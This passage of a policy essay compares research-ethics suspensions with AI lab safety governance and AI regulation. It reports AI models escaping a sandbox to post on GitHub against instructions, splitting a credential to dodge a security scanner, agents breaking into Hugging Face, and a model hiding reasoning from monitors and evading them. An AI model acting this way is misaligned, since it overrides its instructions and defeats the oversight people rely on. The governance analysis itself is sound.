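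Universities also became interested in accreditation, in which outside reviewers assess an institution's protections for participants. An accrediting association started work in 2001, after the actions at Duke and Penn. Reviewers can find weaknesses before an accident, but those who rely on documents may miss the same things OHRP missed before its visit to Hopkins.

Some of the new effort went into protecting institutions. Babb explains that federal auditors mainly check whether an IRB followed the required procedures, and ask for documents to prove it. An IRB is therefore safest in an audit if it records everything, even if the extra records do nothing for participants. Hopkins went from having no minutes for most meetings to collecting verbatim transcripts, and OHRP suggested that it consider alternatives. Its IRBs also used a checklist for consent forms. One member was satisfied with a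 form saying that any alternative treatments would be discussed with the patient, although the rules required the form itself to disclose them.

*Regulatory innovation in the governance of human subjects research* (Burris, 2008) argues that the whole system has become a self-referential, unresponsive and legalistic bureaucracy, and recommends concentrating on more serious risks and letting other bodies share the work. *Regulating Creativity* (Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, 2007) describes how fear of losing funding across a university can lead researchers to comply resentfully or avoid review altogether. An IRB that takes three weeks to approve a psychologist's spelling correction may be worried about a suspension like Duke's.

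Despite these criticisms, some paperwork is useful. Hopkins's missing minutes mattered because without them nobody could check whether a full committee had discussed a study, and often it had not. Paperwork becomes a problem when an IRB produces the record without holding the discussion, or asks a researcher for changes that would matter only to an auditor.

Institutions may voluntarily extend their assurances to research without HHS funding, and more than 90 percent once did. By 2007 the share had fallen to 74 percent, according to Report on Research Compliance (2011). A university might have good administrative reasons for not extending its assurance, but that choice also limits how much research an OHRP suspension can stop.

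### Patients in other people's trials

An institution-wide suspension may do the most harm to people who had nothing to do with the violation. At Duke, doctors turned away patients who were due to receive experimental treatments but had not yet signed consent forms. Henry Friedman, a pediatric oncologist there, said that some had "desperate needs" and that Duke had no treatment to offer them outside a trial. The dean at Hopkins made a similar complaint in News On 6's *Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*.

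The patients turned away did not necessarily lose an effective treatment, since early trials mainly test safety and dosage. OHRP criticized Hopkins's IRBs for treating the hope of benefit in such trials much like a likely benefit. Still, a patient with no other option may reasonably want to take the chance, and even a short delay can matter to someone whose cancer is growing.

Multiplying the number of studies by the length of the halt roughly measures the total interruption. For Duke, 2,000 studies for four days comes to about 22 years of research time, not counting the extra wait for 274 of them. For the Psychiatric Institute, 417 studies for 567 days would be about 650 years, or 30 times as much. That is an upper estimate, since some studies would have ended anyway and some participants could continue. The calculation also counts a brain-imaging study and a cancer trial equally, although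 they differ in urgency. But it shows that the length of a suspension can matter more than the number of studies it stops.

Nobody has compared the patients these suspensions harmed with the participants they protected at any institution. The case for suspending all research is strongest when the fault lies in the review system. At Hopkins, OHRP could not quickly tell which studies an IRB had reviewed properly, because so many IRB meetings had no minutes. If the fault lies with one investigator, the agency should first stop that person's studies and audit a sample of the others.

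An agency could also apply the terms of the Hopkins restart at the start of a suspension, letting studies with a documented full review continue and stopping enrollment in the rest until they had one. Leaders would have a strong reason to act because they could lose much of their research, but patients in trials that the IRB had handled well would not be affected. This approach would work only where records were reliable, which would also give institutions a reason to keep good records.

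### Stoppages in biosafety

In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the select agent registration of the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The reasons included lapses in containment procedures and problems with a new system for decontaminating wastewater. The institute resumed some work in November and full operations the following March. As at Duke, the government acted on poor procedures without waiting for a death. However, the restart took months because the institute had to fix equipment as well as paperwork.

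In April 2025 NIH stopped work at a different Fort Detrick laboratory, its own Integrated Research Facility, citing the conduct of contract staff. NIH owned the laboratory, so it could order a halt without first threatening anyone's funding.

Executive Order 14292, signed in May 2025, provides for a penalty that could last much longer. It directs agencies to add terms to life-science grants and contracts under which a recipient that commits a violation could lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. The government could also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. A university might therefore lose money for hundreds of unrelated projects, and it would remain ineligible even after fixing the problem unless the agency chose to end the penalty early.

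The order also called for a new policy within 120 days on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful. The White House missed that deadline. If agencies use the five-year penalty, they will need a way to shorten it for institutions that correct their mistakes. Otherwise, a university that has already lost its funding will have little to gain from cooperating.

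## What AI safety teams can do short of blocking a launch

Federal agencies could halt research at Duke and Johns Hopkins over the objections of the institutions' leaders. A safety team at a frontier AI developer works for the company's leaders, who can usually overrule it. Much of its influence therefore comes from smaller measures, such as a written objection, a request for more tests, or a proposal to release a new model to fewer users.

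### Who decides at OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, assigns most of these decisions. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

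The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads the test reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and chooses its chair. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice.

Two later OpenAI documents add to this ladder. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union, covers reports to outside authorities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes when staff should pause training or a test because of a serious alert.

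| Measure | Who can take it | Who can overrule them | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a possible breach of the framework | Any employee | The company decides what to do about it | OpenAI promises to track and investigate it |
| Ask for more testing | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | The group's decision and reasons |
| Put conditions on a release or limit who gets access | The group recommends, leadership decides | The board | The group's reasons, and a public account at launch that OpenAI may redact |
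| Pause training or a test after a serious alert | Safety, security and research teams | Not specified | The alert |
| Halt development of a Critical model | Leadership, following the framework | The board | The group's decision and reasons |
| Review a decision at board level | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The full board | Not specified |
| Report an incident outside the company | The company, after checking its legal duties | Not specified | A report to the authority |

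The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, much like Bardach and Kagan's good inspector. Its records are better than those at Eastern University, where minor lapses often went unrecorded. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details, so a researcher who suspects that leadership ignored the group can at least find out what it recommended.

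The options for escalation are weaker near the top. The board's committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework does not describe how the advisory group could bring a case to it. A member who loses an argument with the chief executive may have no way to take the matter further unless the committee asks about it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed. In the original version of its framework, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

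Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. But an employee who wants a pause can no longer point to a promise and has to persuade executives that pausing is a good idea.

A defender of the change could reply that the old promise was never very credible. Stopping alone might hand the lead to a less careful rival, and executives who believe this may find a reason not to stop. Ayres and Braithwaite made a similar point about agencies whose only sanction is too drastic to use. But their remedy was to add milder sanctions below the drastic one, and a general freedom to pause doesn't specify when to pause.

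OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are specific conditions that a safety team can check, although executives still decide whether the company has met them.

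Employees at Anthropic can also report a breach. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, whom staff could notify anonymously. In early 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. Asking informally is a good first step because someone unsure about a rule may not want to accuse a colleague of breaking it.

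Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave committees a larger role in its 2025 framework. When a model came close to a dangerous capability, corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were to review and approve the response plan. This arrangement looks more like a university's review committee, except that the company creates these bodies and can change their powers.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

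#### A model that staff had to stop using

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company cut off its employees' access to a model built to work alone for long periods. During one evaluation, the model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on the public site GitHub. Another time, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

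OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior, partly because its controls covered only one action at a time. After pausing access, the company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged everything the monitor missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

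OpenAI stopped the activity, found out what was wrong, and let it resume gradually once there was evidence that the fix worked, which is close to what an inspector should do about a procedure that could kill someone. The government restored the assurances at Duke and Hopkins based on a plan, whereas OpenAI had at least tried its changes on past failures. However, OpenAI chose the cases and judged the results itself.

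#### The August training pause

OpenAI's next pause affected training. Agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its research clusters, OpenAI immediately paused work that let a frontier model run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

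For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first so that the people studying the problem would not have to wait behind everyone else.

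OpenAI's new emergency rule applies when its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to continue, whereas at most universities it falls on the safety officer who wants to stop the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

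#### A restricted release

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a new model it was testing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

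OpenAI stopped only part of the work. It continued smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls, and restarted the large run on August 28. An outsider can't easily tell whether this satisfied the instruction, because the 2025 framework gives example safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was still rewriting it.

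On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the company would not yet give a date for the general release. OpenAI released the model generally two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning.

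The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. OpenAI ran a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without the usual safeguards, the previous model attacked them in 56 percent of runs, and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

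OpenAI released Astra anyway, with monitoring of all outside use that involves tools. The release may have been reasonable, since the model behaved better when nobody asked it to misbehave. But the monitoring was partly there in case that judgment was wrong, and OpenAI had just found that monitoring was becoming less reliable. Forkast, a weak source for this kind of claim, reported that two researchers had publicly said they were deeply concerned about the decline.

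OpenAI also barred its own staff from using Astra or similar models until the models had passed an alignment evaluation. The company does not say who decides whether a model has passed. For a safety team, this restriction may matter as much as the public launch, because the July failures and the Hugging Face attack both happened before any release.

Safety teams can also set conditions after a launch. The *Preparedness Framework* requires a new review if a change in how people use a model makes its safety report out of date. In late September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra to the model's system card, the public report on its safety tests. An agent that never stops working needs different tests from a chatbot, so the safety team has a reason to reopen questions it settled at launch.

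#### Who made the decisions

Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the pause as the company's second in three months.

OpenAI does not name a decision-maker in its accounts of the July and August pauses and of Astra's release. It writes that "we" paused access, slowed down or held back a run. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the August pause followed from OpenAI's commitment to intervene when its models' capabilities outpace its ability to make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

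These decisions pass one of the tests for symbolic compliance, because safety concerns stopped real work at considerable expense. The safety team's contribution is much less clear. The public record would look the same whether executives acted after months of warnings from the team, after its first phone call, or on their own after an embarrassing attack. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need the advisory group's recommendations and the dates leadership received them.

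### Does persuasion have what it needs?

#### Staff who stay

The repeated game in Scholz's model depends on people expecting to deal with each other again. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The team assessed whether models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Constantin (2026) updated *OpenAI preparedness team* with the company's statement that the team remains. OpenAI told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

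The departures are easier to establish than the reorganization. ETV Bharat, citing the Financial Times, lists the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar among people who had recently left. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February and was moving to work on self-improving AI. Over about two years, OpenAI had already dissolved three other groups concerned with long-term risks: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

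Staff turnover may do less damage inside a lab than it would in a system of annual inspections. Safety staff and model developers deal with each other many times a year, so even a one-year relationship gives both sides reason to cooperate. Turnover probably does more harm through the loss of informal knowledge. A new head of preparedness can read the advisory group's past decisions, but may not learn which manager promised to fix a problem in the next version.

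The reorganization could also help. A cyber specialist who sits with the cyber researchers will hear about problems earlier, as Eastern's radiation staff did when they collected waste from the laboratories. But it may leave nobody to compare problems across areas or speak for all the specialists when they disagree with an executive. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lets the head of preparedness propose changes to its rules, so it matters whether someone still holds that post and has time for it.

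#### A threat that people believe

After three months of pauses, a researcher at OpenAI has good reason to believe that the company will stop training if something goes badly wrong. Few professors at Eastern had similar reason to believe they would lose their laboratories. But carrying out the threat is up to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If a safety officer tells a product manager that she will ask for a delay, the manager has to guess whether Altman would agree.

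She needs a case, ideally one that other employees heard about, in which leadership backed the safety team before an incident. Astra's delay comes closest, because OpenAI acted on test results without waiting for Astra to attack anyone. But the Hugging Face attack by another model had already made everyone nervous.

#### Ally or obstacle

There is no good evidence on how most AI researchers regard their safety colleagues. In Gray and Silbey's study, the professors who saw regulators as obstacles hardly ever met them, whereas AI researchers often meet safety staff and may work on the same models as them.

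Researchers could still resent the monitor. They compete for computing power, and a monitor that adds 20 percent to the computing power an experiment needs leaves less for the next one. OpenAI's first safeguards were deliberately cautious when it restored access to the long-running model, and it has since adjusted them to cause fewer needless interruptions. Employees can also resume a session that the monitor stopped by mistake. This makes the system less annoying, but people who see many false alarms may start clicking "continue" without reading them.

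Safety staff can be unhappy with the relationship too. Jan Leike, a senior researcher who helped found the Superalignment team, resigned in 2024 and complained publicly that safety culture at OpenAI had come second to impressive products. An employee who leaves in protest is not typical, but his complaint suggests that he thought persuasion had stopped working.

#### Rules that suit the work

AI developers revise their rules much faster than governments do, and have had to. OpenAI's tests for short tasks missed what a model would do over many hours, and its controls on single actions could not detect a harmful series of steps that each looked harmless. When Astra approached the Critical threshold, the framework required OpenAI to stop but had no detailed standard for starting again.

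Vague rules are also hard to enforce. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally do not say how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. If the standard is only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a safety officer cannot tell a colleague that he has failed to meet it. She can only say that she is not convinced, and he can dispute her judgment.

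### Where the university comparison breaks down

AI developers are in a race, so a delayed launch is expensive, whereas a chemist who starts an experiment two weeks late hardly changes the university's income. People familiar with OpenAI's finances put its annual revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025, and ETV Bharat links much of the growth to a model released five weeks earlier. Anthropic's revenue had reportedly grown from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Safety teams have to ask for delays even though everyone in the company knows they are expensive.

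Because a safety researcher shares the developers' expertise, she can read the training code herself and is harder to dismiss as an outsider. But people with the same background can overlook the same things. Some AI safety staff also help train the model they later assess, whereas a university biosafety officer would not normally design the virus she assesses.

An AI safety team also oversees a model rather than a person. A professor may resent a sanction, and responsive regulation is largely about avoiding that resentment. Pausing a model offends only the people who wanted to use it. A safety team can therefore restrict a model early and heavily while staying on good terms with the people who built it, provided they accept that the restriction is not a judgment on them.

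The most important difference is that AI developers have no equivalent of a university's institutional review board, whose refusal a provost cannot override. OpenAI's chief executive can approve a launch that the Safety Advisory Group opposes, and only the company's board can reverse the decision. The group is also harder to protect from pressure than a review board, because the chief executive it advises appoints all its members.

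### A test that is unfinished two weeks before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch an AI agent in 14 days. The safety team has planned 400 long test tasks to measure how often the agent tries to get around a security restriction. The team has finished 120 tasks with no violations and completes 10 more each day. The product manager says the results look good and the launch should go ahead.

The team can calculate how much reassurance the test results give. If the agent violates the restriction in a fraction f of tasks, the chance of seeing no violations in n tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/n, so a violation rate of up to about 3/n is still reasonably possible after n tests with no violations.

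| Clean tests finished | Violation rate still possible | Violations a day if customers run 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (now) | 2.5% | 250 |
| 260 (at launch, at the current pace) | 1.2% | 115 |
| 400 (the full plan) | 0.75% | 75 |

Doubling the pace to 20 tests a day would complete the plan just in time, so the team should first ask for more computing power. The product manager will probably agree, since a delay would be worse for him. The table also shows that even after the full test, there could still be as many as 75 violations a day, so the company needs a monitor in any case. All of this assumes that the test tasks resemble what customers will do, an assumption that turned out to be wrong for OpenAI in July.

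If the computing power doesn't arrive, the team should write down its objection while there is still time to act on it. The objection should include what testing is missing, what harm that testing might reveal and what result would change the team's mind. An executive can do little with "We are not comfortable." At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could then formally request further evaluation, which would put the disagreement on record about a week before the launch.

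The next option is to keep the launch date but restrict the release. The company could release the agent with a one-hour limit on each task, or allow longer tasks only for a few hundred testers. It would keep most of the publicity and revenue, and the team would finish its tests before many people used the untested feature. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend this, but leadership has to accept it. A condition like this needs an end date or a test result that would lift it, or the product team will suspect it is permanent.

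If leadership refuses any condition, the argument is about whether to wait. If the launch would bring in $5 billion a year, a two-week delay costs about $190 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so assume a disaster would cause $200 billion in damage. Waiting is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the missing tests would prevent such a disaster. But the company might pay for only a tenth of the damage. An executive who considers only the company's losses would wait only if the chance were above about 1 in 100, even if he and the safety team agreed about every technical fact.

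Leadership may still overrule the team. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could foreseeably change that judgment. The team should ask leadership to name the unfinished tests in that document. If the 300th task then produces a violation four days after launch, the team can point to a condition that leadership has already accepted and ask it to switch off long tasks the same day.

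The sequence would be different if the agent broke out of its sandbox on the 121st task. The team should then immediately stop the agent's access to anything outside the test, before writing a memo. OpenAI's 30-minute rule seems right for this case. The launch can wait until people understand what happened.

### Persuasion or a veto

One argument for relying mostly on persuasion is that safety teams depend on researchers to mention odd results that no test was looking for. A researcher who knows that one awkward conversation could block a year's work may keep quiet or wait until after the launch. OpenAI found its long-running model's bad behavior through limited, monitored use by its own staff, and might have learned of it later if they had been afraid to use the model.

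A veto could also make the team weaker over time. Executives who cannot overrule a safety officer will take more interest in who gets the job. At OpenAI, they already choose the members of the advisory group. They might appoint someone agreeable or keep the officer busy with minor products. A team without a veto is less of a threat, so leadership has less reason to control it.

Blocking a launch can also do harm, because a model like Astra can help defenders find security flaws before criminals do. Safety staff may not see these benefits as clearly as the risks, and others will blame them more for a disaster than for a delay. A team that makes the final decision on launches could easily become too cautious, as the medicines officer did when she faced a severe personal penalty.

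The argument for a veto is that a safety team that can only advise is in a weak position close to a deadline. By then the company has told customers a date, and everyone who wants to launch can say precisely what the company would lose by waiting. The safety team can only give a probability of harm. If it persuades the company to wait, a product manager can reopen the argument the next day, so the team has to win every time.

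Fortune (2025) reported a dispute at OpenAI about the burden of proof for releasing a model. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, argued that a new statement of its safety philosophy tipped it towards release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. An unfinished test cannot supply such evidence. If the safety team had a veto, an unfinished test would mean no launch, and the product manager would have a reason to help finish it.

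Some events of 2026 are consistent with either view. OpenAI's leadership paused expensive work several times even though no formal veto forced it to, so a persuasive team may be enough when executives are worried. But those executives were worried largely because an attack had already happened. Anthropic's rewritten policy shows how quickly a company can withdraw a commitment that would have bound its executives, and a veto created by internal policy would be just as easy to repeal.

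A narrow veto seems better than a general one or none. The company could let its head of safety veto the release of Critical models only, because a mistake with those could be irreversible, and leave everything else to persuasion. The board, not the chief executive, would appoint and dismiss her. A veto would last 30 days, and within that time she would have to say which test or safeguard was missing. Only the full board could override her, and it would have to do so in writing.

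This would slow few launches, because few models are Critical, and the time limit would discourage refusals based on a vague feeling. It would still work only if the board was willing to disappoint investors. In the example of the unfinished test, she would have no veto unless the agent was Critical, and the team could get its extra computing power only by asking for it.

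## External AI regulators and their sanctions

A regulator with legal powers could supply the credible threat that an AI company's safety team lacks, because the company can revoke a veto it gave its head of safety but cannot repeal a law. The European Union has an almost complete escalation ladder for AI developers. California has reporting duties and small fines, and the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements.

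### The European ladder

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model, the kind that companies build into chatbots and agents, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties began in 2025, but the AI Office, which supervises the developers for the European Commission, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

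Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act provide these measures:

| Measure | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discuss a problem with the developer before demanding anything |
| Information request | Ask for documents, with a possible fine for a false or incomplete answer |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or have independent experts test it |
| Required measures | Tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk |
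| Market restriction | Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Fine | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can impose the fine for failures at several of the other steps, such as refusing access for an evaluation, so the fine does not really belong at the top of the pyramid. The Act also allows de-escalation, since a developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

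The strictest measure, recalling a model from the European market, doesn't stop its developer from training it or using it internally in San Francisco. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so banning sales would not have prevented the attack. By contrast, a university that loses its federal assurance has to stop the research itself.

For a large developer, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of revenue. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $40 billion could save $190 million by launching two weeks early, as in the example of the unfinished test, and that skipping the test broke the law. The maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, so skipping the test would lose money on average if the chance of that fine was above about 16 percent. If the fine were smaller, the chance would have to be higher for the company to lose money.

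The Commission may find a large fine hard to justify. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no governance system can prevent every failure, so regulators will find it difficult to impose stringent penalties for isolated failures. The paper predicts that this will reduce an apparently absolute duty to something like due diligence. OpenAI could describe the Hugging Face attack as an isolated failure, but that would be less persuasive after its agents also probed government websites.

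### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission started gently. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" even after the new powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission privately about their summer hacking incidents before announcing them, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express).

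The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The Commission included guidance on how to conduct an outside evaluation with the questions.

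The other set went to companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had also not taken part in the AI Office's informal talks about compliance. This is responsive regulation in the narrow sense, since the Office escalated against companies that had ignored its friendlier approach. The Office decided which companies to send the safety questions to by how advanced their models were, whether or not they had cooperated.

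It is less clear whether anyone could have refused to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. All the companies replied to the safety questions, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, so none of them tested whether it could refuse.

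The Commission then asked about the incidents themselves. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions. The questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the company had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

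In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So in its first four months of enforcement, the Commission used the bottom two rungs and asked increasingly specific questions. If the report is right, the Commission will have taken about as long to move beyond questions as the American government took to suspend research at Duke.

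#### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission has a reasonable argument, because a developer's duty to manage a model's risks would mean little if it did not cover the riskiest months. But the companies can cite the wording of the exemption. If they win, the Commission could ask how a model behaves after release but would have no authority over the experiments in which agents have escaped. A regulator that escalates on a doubtful legal basis also risks losing in court, and companies would then take its informal requests less seriously.

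### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
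- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. It does not require an independent audit. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

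SB 53 resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that firms do not need government approval for their rules. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer is easier to sue over precise promises than vague ones, so the law may discourage the commitments that would be most useful to the developer's own safety team.

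An early dispute over SB 53 was about how to interpret a sentence in OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

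The reporting duty is also narrower than it sounds. A model's escape counts as a critical safety incident if the loss of control causes death or injury. It also counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent's break-in to another company's servers might not qualify if it hurts nobody. Regulators most need to hear about near misses like this, because there is still time to act before anyone dies.

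New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. This increase gives New York a limited form of escalation, although even $3 million is less than an hour's revenue for the largest developers.

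### Washington

Federal oversight of AI safety is mostly voluntary. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine major models before and after release. The center can tell a company about a problem but cannot delay a launch.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it may still help an employee who asks why the company has not brought in an external auditor.

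The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has the legal power to demand documents and bring cases over unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include advertising safeguards that a company doesn't use. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind, only for breaking an earlier order. In September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

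| Measure | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Yes | Regular summaries and incident reports | Yes |
| Test the model | Yes | Missing | Missing |
| Order better safeguards | Yes | Missing | Only through a settlement or litigation |
| Fine | Up to 3 percent of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | Usually only for breaking an earlier order |
| Stop sales | Yes | Missing | Only through a settlement or litigation |
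| Stop training or internal use | No clear power | Missing | Only through a settlement or litigation |

California's enforcement pyramid is missing some levels, so its attorney general is left with a fine that a large company can easily afford. His best threat is probably bad publicity, as it was for the British water inspectors.

### How well the pyramid suits AI developers

#### A few powerful companies

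About ten companies received the Commission's safety questions, so the AI Office can give each one far more attention than OHRP can give each of thousands of review boards. The AI Office and the companies also expect to deal with each other for years, and in Scholz's game that expectation makes cooperation worthwhile.

In Grabosky and Braithwaite's survey, regulators that oversaw a few companies in one industry tended to prosecute less. The risk of capture will grow if the AI Office comes to rely on former developers, but the people best able to assess a frontier model have often worked on one. A regulator that avoids hiring them may be independent but unable to understand the answers to its questions.

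The companies also have political protection. Soares recounts that after the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Europe has no frontier AI company of its own, so European businesses could not easily replace a leading model if the Commission ordered its withdrawal. A developer may therefore reasonably doubt that the Commission would do so.

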